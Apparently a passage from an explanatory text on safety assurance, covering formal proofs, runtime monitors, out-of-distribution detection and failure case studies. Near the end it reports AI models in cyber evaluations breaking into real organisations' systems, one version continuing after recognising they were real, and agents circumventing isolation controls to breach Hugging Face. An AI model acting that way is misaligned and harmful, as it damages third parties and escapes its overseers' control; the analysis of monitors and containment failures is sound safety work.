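Someone who has to choose a target can start with properties that lie entirely inside a computer and move outwards. The proof covers less of the claim at each step:

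| Target | What a proof can establish | What needs evidence about the world |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | No run writes outside its permitted memory | The processor matches its description, and users run the verified binary |
| Faithful translation of a program, for example from C to Rust | The new program gives the same results as the old one for every permitted input | The old program did what people wanted |
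| Access rules | No request gets through without the required permission | The permissions are sensible, nobody has stolen a password, and no hidden channel leaks data |
| Refusing listed DNA sequences | The machine rejects every order that matches the list | The list includes the dangerous sequences, and nobody can assemble them from harmless-looking orders |
| Physical limits in a plant | The tank doesn't overflow for any modelled rain and drainage | Rainfall, the state of the drain, the accuracy of the gauge |
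| No collisions in traffic | The car avoids everyone who moves as the world model allows | Grip, sensors, and how people actually move |
| No harm from advice | Little more than formal features of the text, such as the absence of a given password | Nearly everything, including who reads the advice and what they do |

Formal guarantees of security properties hold only under the conditions included in the environment model, which may omit a processor that leaks secrets through timing. Descriptions of these guarantees tend to overstate them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes them as holding "under all possible conditions".

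Engineers can sometimes rely on hardware for part of the evidence they need. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a design for protecting AI models from the most capable states. In this design, verified protocols govern how separate parts of the building exchange data, and devices called data diodes let data through in only one direction. A software bug can't reverse a diode. Someone still has to check that it was installed the right way round, but that is much easier than looking for every possible leak in a program.

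In the lower rows, it usually helps to look for a property higher up that removes most of the danger. Dalrymple and colleagues argue similarly that nobody can formally define what counts as a correctly recognised pedestrian, but that "the car doesn't hit anything" is easy to define for the whole vehicle. The office with the email assistant can't prove that the assistant will never make a harmful payment, because "harmful" depends on invoices, suppliers and fraudsters. It could instead prove that no payment leaves the bank without confirmation from one of two named employees. The proof would hold for every prompt an attacker might write, including those no tester thought of. The office would still need to find out whether the two employees read what they confirm, perhaps by slipping in a few false invoices.

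## Detecting a failed assumption in use and tracing the cause

Slipping in false invoices shows whether the two employees who review them were reading carefully that week. A *runtime monitor* is a component that makes this kind of check continuously, testing during operation whether stated assumptions still hold. When it raises an alarm, the system switches to a *fallback*, a simpler behaviour that ideally relies on fewer assumptions.

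Engineers use two kinds of monitor. An *assumption monitor* compares a measurement with a number in the safety claim. In the braking car, it would raise an alarm whenever the brakes were fully on and the car was slowing by less than 8 m/s². An *out-of-distribution detector* scores how much each input differs from the training data, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. It might react to snow even if nobody had thought to list it, but an alarm doesn't show which assumption failed, or whether one did.

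### Monitors built from written requirements

Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, describe a way to turn written safety requirements into assumption monitors automatically. An engineer first writes the requirement in a formal language for signals that change over time. One example is:

*G((distance < 30 and pedestrian) → F[0, 0.1](confidence > 0.8))*

*G* means "always" and *F*[0, 0.1] means "at some point within 0.1 s". The formula therefore requires the network's confidence to exceed 0.8 within 0.1 s whenever a pedestrian is less than 30 m away. Software then converts the formula into a small program that monitors the network's inputs and outputs.

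Yang and Wang tested a similar rule in the simulator CARLA. Under this rule, the network had to keep its confidence in a nearby pedestrian above 0.8 in at least 90 per cent of video frames. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenes. In 100 scenes with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the network broke the rule 31 times and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. In one scene, a low sun hid a pedestrian from the network for 12 frames, and the monitor detected that a pedestrian it had been tracking had vanished.

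The samples are small. Yang and Wang put the upper limit on the false-alarm rate at 3.6 per cent. By the usual calculation for so few failures, the monitor might miss up to 19 per cent of failures in scenes like these.

In both misses, the network confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, and no rule covered that. The researchers propose a rule that forbids labelling a real pedestrian as a statue. This works in a simulator, where the software has a record of which objects are pedestrians. On a street, the monitor would need another sensor to identify them, because the network's own labels were wrong.

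### Handing over while the fallback still works

Engineers often combine a monitor and a fallback in a design called the *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It has three parts:

- an advanced controller, perhaps a neural network, which drives the car in normal use;
- a simple controller, which engineers have proved safe under weaker assumptions;
- a switch, which decides which controller is in charge.

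As at the waterworks, the proof covers only the simple parts, here the simple controller and the switch. The simple controller can't rescue the car from every situation, so the switch has to act early. At each step, the switch checks whether the simple controller could still keep the car safe one step later, whatever the advanced controller does in between. If not, it immediately hands control to the simple controller.

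Suppose the simple controller assumes braking of only 4 m/s², enough for a wet road. It needs 60 m to stop from 20 m/s, including the distance covered during the reaction time. If the switch checks every 0.1 s and the car can't exceed 20 m/s, the car can travel up to 2 m between checks, so the switch must hand over with at least 62 m left. If it hands over at 55 m, the car hits the obstacle at about 6.3 m/s, or 23 km/h, even though the alarm was correct.

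The monitor that measures deceleration is worse, because it can detect a slippery road only after the car has braked hard. With an obstacle 40 m ahead on a wet road, the car travels 10 m before the brakes act and another 5 m during the 0.25 s the monitor takes to confirm that braking is weak. The car is then moving at 19 m/s and needs 45 m to stop, but has only 25 m left. No fallback that relies on the brakes can prevent this crash, though the alarm might help prevent a later one.

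A more useful monitor would detect rain, or slight wheel slip in ordinary driving, before the car needs to stop. The car could then slow to 16 m/s, a speed from which it can stop within 40 m on a wet road. Slowing gently, at 2 m/s², takes two seconds, during which the car may still be unable to stop in time. Early signals are also less direct measures of grip. A rain sensor will raise some false alarms on roads that are wet but not slippery, and it will miss some roads that are dry but oily.

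Designers need to plan the fallback as carefully as the alarm. Yang and Wang distinguish three kinds of system. *Fail-safe* systems go to a low-risk state such as a controlled stop, *fail-operational* systems switch to a backup and keep working, and *fail-degraded* systems continue more cautiously, for example at a lower speed. A controlled stop on a clear motorway can itself cause a crash, so false alarms can be dangerous.

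### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one situation in 1,000 is out-of-distribution. A detector catches 95 per cent of those situations and raises false alarms on 5 per cent of familiar ones. That sounds good, but in 100,000 situations:

- 100 are out-of-distribution, and the detector catches 95 of them;
- 99,900 are familiar, and the detector raises false alarms on 4,995 of them.

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are right, or about 2 per cent. In general, if a share *r* of situations is out-of-distribution, the detector catches a share *c* of those, and *f* is its false-alarm rate, then

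*share of alarms that are right = rc / (rc + (1 − r)f)*

With *r* = 0.001 and *c* = 0.95, the false-alarm rate has to be very low before most alarms mean anything:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms in 100,000 situations | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,995 | 2% |
| 1% | 999 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 90% |

A human supervisor who sees more than 50 false alarms for every true one will probably start to ignore the alarms. The same detector may be acceptable if the fallback it triggers is only to slow down a little.

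Requiring two detectors to agree would help if their errors were independent. The false-alarm rate would fall to 0.25 per cent and about 27 per cent of alarms would be right, though the share of unfamiliar situations caught would fall to 90 per cent. But a dirty windscreen would probably set off both detectors, just as separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

### Detectors on realistic changes

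Many detectors treat an image as unusual if the classifier gives no label a high score. Others measure how far the network's internal activity on the image is from its activity on training images. How well these detectors perform depends heavily on the test.

*Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports a particularly hard test. Detectors had to accept familiar kinds of object with a changed appearance, such as sketches and artworks, and flag ordinary photos of unfamiliar kinds. Fourteen existing detectors had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.69, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, and the paper's new method reached 0.80. The existing detectors had false-positive rates of 79 to 98 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for the new method.

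Researchers usually set the threshold so that a detector accepts 95 per cent of familiar images. The false-positive rate is the share of unfamiliar images that it wrongly accepts. If that is the convention here, the best existing detector caught about 21 per cent of unfamiliar images and the new one 44 per cent. If one image in 1,000 were unfamiliar, fewer than one alarm in 100 would be for an unfamiliar image. Detectors do better on easier tests, but a safety claim needs results for the changes that the system will meet in use.

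A buyer also cannot simply choose the top detector in a published ranking. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) found that the best detector changed from one collection of images to another. It also found that a supposedly unfamiliar image in an older benchmark duplicated one from the familiar collection. *TASTE* (2026) tested several kinds of change, including 19 types of image damage such as blur, fog and snow, and also found that performance varied widely with the dataset and the type of damage.

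Detection is difficult partly because engineers design networks to give the same answer when an object moves a few pixels or the light changes slightly, but also want the outputs to reveal such changes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that a network's outputs are therefore a poor way to detect these changes. Training a network to be unsure about strange inputs often made it less accurate on mildly altered ones.

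Some changes in appearance need a detector, although one response is to use detectors only for new kinds of object and expect the network to cope with everything else. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026), which deals with medical images among others, points out that some changes hide the details a doctor needs for a diagnosis. In those cases, the network shouldn't try to answer. For the car, the network should cope with light mist but the detector should raise an alarm in thick fog, and somebody has to decide where to set the boundary.

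### When detection can be learned

Whether more training data would solve the problem is partly a mathematical question, which Zhen Fang and colleagues took up in 2022. Fang, Li and Liu (2024) develop the theory in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. Roughly, detection is *learnable* if some method, given enough familiar examples, gets as close as we like to the best available detector, whatever the unfamiliar inputs are. Fang, Li and Liu derive a condition that every learnable case must satisfy, and prove that detection is not learnable in several settings.

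A toy example shows the difficulty. Suppose image brightness runs from 0 to 1, and familiar images are spread evenly over that range. In use, half the images are unfamiliar and all of these fall within one tenth of the range, but the training data don't show which tenth. Someone who knew which tenth it was would flag only the images in it. They would catch every unfamiliar image and wrongly flag a tenth of the familiar ones, so 5 per cent of all decisions would be wrong.

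A learner who doesn't know has to choose some number *k* of the ten parts to flag. Averaged over the ten possibilities, the error is

*½ × k/10 + ½ × (1 − k/10) = ½*

The first term counts false alarms and the second counts misses. The learner does no better than a coin toss for any *k*, even with another million familiar images.

The example fails because familiar and unfamiliar images overlap. If familiar images all had a brightness between 0.3 and 0.7, and unfamiliar ones always fell outside that range, a detector could flag anything darker than the darkest training image or brighter than the brightest, and it would improve with more data. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that some conditions of their impossibility theorems may not hold in practice. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) also relaxes the definition of learnability,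 letting the number of examples needed differ from case to case instead of requiring one number to suffice for all. Several of the negative results then become positive.

Detectors can still be useful, but the theorems make it unreasonable to claim that one will notice every kind of novelty. Developers should state which kinds a detector has caught in tests.

### Five steps after a failure

Some assumptions will fail without an alarm, or with one that comes too late. An investigator can then trace the failure in five steps:

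1. State the assumption as a sentence that can be false. For Lufthansa 2904 it was that an aircraft on the runway has its weight on both main gears or its wheels spinning.
2. Find where anyone wrote it down, whether in a specification, a comment in the code, a contract or nowhere.
3. Establish what the world did instead, preferably from recordings made at the time.
4. Name a check that would have exposed the difference beforehand.
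5. Decide whether that check looked worthwhile at the time, or only in hindsight.

The fifth step is the easiest to get wrong. Suppose a team receives 200 similar alerts a year and one of them precedes a disaster. A rule that required the team to stop work for that alert would have required it to stop 200 times, but an investigator who reads only that one may think the team should obviously have stopped. It is fairer to ask whether a sensible general rule would have required the check even if nobody could have guessed the particular fault.

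### Ariane 5 flight 501

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) reconstructs what happened:

1. The rocket had two inertial reference units, which measured its orientation and movement. One was active and the other was a backup. They had identical hardware and software, and the software was nearly the same as on Ariane 4.
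2. A routine for aligning the units before launch kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. Ariane 4 had needed this so that the crew could quickly resume an interrupted countdown, which happened once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need it.
3. The routine calculated a value related to horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit whole number, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity much faster than Ariane 4 in early flight, and the value was too large.
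4. The error shut down the backup unit. Within the next 72-millisecond cycle it shut down the active one too.
5. The active unit sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to their limits, the rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, and it broke up.

The units detected the error, but the fallback didn't work. The specification required a unit to stop its processor after any such error and let the other take over. That makes sense for a random hardware fault, which rarely hits both units at once, but it doesn't help with a software error that both share. The Board noted that the units could have kept supplying their best estimates, and that the calculation that failed no longer had any purpose.

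The assumption was that the value would fit into 16 bits. Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error, but protected only four to keep the processor's workload below 80 per cent. They believed the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin, but didn't record their reasoning in the code. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification, and the Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check the unprotected variables. It concluded that the paperwork had obscured the assumption from outside reviewers, though not deliberately.

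Engineers could have exposed the error on the ground by putting a unit on a turntable and feeding it simulated acceleration signals for the planned flight. The Ariane 5 engineers had intended to include the real units in simulations of the whole flight, but they dropped this plan in 1992 and used software substitutes. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board considered the reasons technically valid, but saw a definite risk in assuming that separate tests, or earlier use on Ariane 4, had validated such critical equipment.

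The overflow was hard to foresee, and the Board acknowledged that reviewers don't easily find errors of this type among thousands of others. Testing a component on the trajectory it will fly is a sensible general rule that doesn't depend on foreseeing a particular error, and the project had once planned to follow it. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) lists the corrections, which included turning the alignment off after lift-off and running real trajectories through the units' electronics.

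### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote assistant that it can proceed, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these confirmations as a precaution early in deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. On 20 December, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals.

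Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. At about 5 pm, the requests began to far exceed their usual number. Answers took longer, and some cars waited at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

The company counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a car needing outside help. In more than 96 per cent of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. Not all of the stops involved dark signals. The SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported more than 1,500 stalled taxis, but there were only 829 cars in the area, so that figure must refer to stops. It also reported 63 manual retrievals and at least three cars that hindered emergency services, with one ambulance delayed by 40 minutes.

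According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants. Suppose that all 70 were on duty for 800 cars and that each answer took one minute. Ignoring random variation, the number of cars standing still would depend on how long each one drove between requests:

| Driving time between requests | Cars standing still | Wait for an answer, including the minute it takes |
|---|---|---|
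| 60 minutes | 13 | 1 minute |
| 20 minutes | 38 | 1 minute |
| 10 minutes | 100 | 1.4 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 450 | 6.4 minutes |
| 2 minutes | 660 | 9.4 minutes |

From the second row to the fourth, each car's requests per minute of driving increase fourfold, but the number of stopped cars increases nearly twelvefold. The assistants can answer at most 70 requests a minute, so the queue grows until so many cars are waiting that new requests fall to that rate. The numbers are invented, but any shared fallback with limited capacity behaves this way.

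The failed assumption was that the assistants could keep up with requests. Testing one car at a time can't check this, even 10,000 times, because each request gets a prompt answer. A trial with hundreds of simulated requests at once could have checked it. Planning such a trial wouldn't have taken much foresight, since power cuts had happened before and Waymo knew how much its fleet had grown. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, called the event an "operational management failure" and saw no apparent fault in the cars' software (Fortune, 2025).

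The hotline that the city used to reach Waymo was overloaded too. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency dispatchers called it 31 times and once waited 53 minutes. Waymo says its cars had no notable problems in the early hours, but the head of the city's emergency department said trouble began almost immediately.

Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, which is in effect a runtime monitor for the assumption that failed. It can also now mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there ask for help less often.

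### Test environments that were not isolated

AI companies measure how well their models can attack computer systems, often with the usual safeguards switched off. This is safe only if the test environment is isolated from real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes incidents in which it was not.

Anthropic's instructions told its AI model Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. The environment was in fact connected, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied it. Different versions of Claude gained access to the systems of three real organisations, mostly in the belief that these were part of the exercise. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late July, when a similar disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to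 review 141,006 test runs. It found six runs that had led to a break-in. The two organisations it had reached by then hadn't noticed anything.

The failed assumption was that the environment had no internet connection. The instructions for every affected run stated this, but nobody had confirmed it. The statement may even have made matters worse, because Claude used it as a reason to treat signs of a real system as part of a realistic simulation, which is roughly the reverse of recognising a test.

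The models also responded differently as evidence mounted that the system was real. One version recognised this in all four of its runs and continued anyway. Another suspected it but then convinced itself otherwise, and the newest stopped. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. That description fits the open connection better than the four runs in which the model continued. Anthropic cautions that three incidents are too few to compare the versions.

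Anthropic names two checks that could have helped: verifying every possible path from the environment to the internet before the tests, and monitoring the logs during them. Neither idea depends on hindsight, because people who rely on a barrier normally check that it is closed.

OpenAI had deliberately isolated the AI agents it was testing, but in July they circumvented the controls and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI explains in its incident report that it had based the controls on its understanding of the threat at the time. A monitoring tool had raised an alarm on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to the evaluation, decided that they didn't need to stop it, and didn't use the available fallback.

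OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a quicker response. The headline of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) makes the signs look clearer than they probably were at the time. Still, staff had established that the agents were using the network in a way nobody had planned. A rule to stop any test when that happens would have applied on 27 June, without anyone having to predict the Hugging Face breach.

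A second alarm, on 5 July, did lead OpenAI to take the affected service offline and repair it. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet the next day. The company concluded that establishing a security guarantee once isn't enough, because systems change and people accidentally introduce new gaps.

### Unwritten, unchecked, or checked elsewhere

The cases call for different repairs, depending on what had happened to the assumption before the failure:

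| Case | Assumption | State before the failure | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5 | The value fits into 16 bits | Agreed, but absent from the specification | State each component's operating limits |
| Anthropic's tests | The environment has no internet access | Written but unchecked | Test the barrier before relying on it |
| San Francisco | Remote assistants can keep up with requests | Checked in smaller outages | Repeat the check as the fleet grows |
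| OpenAI's tests | The controls can contain the agents | Based on an earlier view of the threat | Attack the controls again with each stronger AI model |

The Ariane 5 row could also be marked "checked under other conditions", because the software had worked well on Ariane 4. That success gave people little reason to look for an unwritten assumption. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board wanted to require a statement of operating limits for every critical device, and argued that it would have revealed the conflict with the new trajectory. Anthropic's case suggests that the statement should also name a person who has to check each limit, and San Francisco's that it should include the conditions of the last check.

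### Why these accidents don't give a rate

None of this shows how often assumptions fail. Accidents chosen because an assumption failed will all contain a failed assumption. Choosing accidents at random would not help much either, because when a system causes harm that a logically valid safety argument ruled out, at least one premise must have been false. Anyone who follows the five steps will therefore find a false premise after almost any such accident.

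Calculating a failure rate also requires the total number of systems. Three failures would be a rate of 1 per cent among 300 systems and one in a million among 3 million, but the accident reports would be the same. Accident reports also leave out false assumptions that did no harm, as when the drain at the waterworks was blocked on a day with moderate rain. A near miss may be recorded only in an internal email, without the public inquiry that follows the loss of a rocket.

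Anthropic's review is closer to a measurement, because it started from a large set of runs rather than from a known accident. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. But four of the six involved the same organisation and scenario, so they weren't separate events. The figure also counts only break-ins, not open connections, which may have existed in many runs where Claude never used them. It can't be applied to other companies' tests.

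To estimate how often assumptions are false, reviewers would have to draw them at random from systems in use, including those that have never had an accident, and check each one. If they checked 300 separate assumptions and found none false, they could be 95 per cent confident that at most 1 per cent of assumptions in such systems are false.
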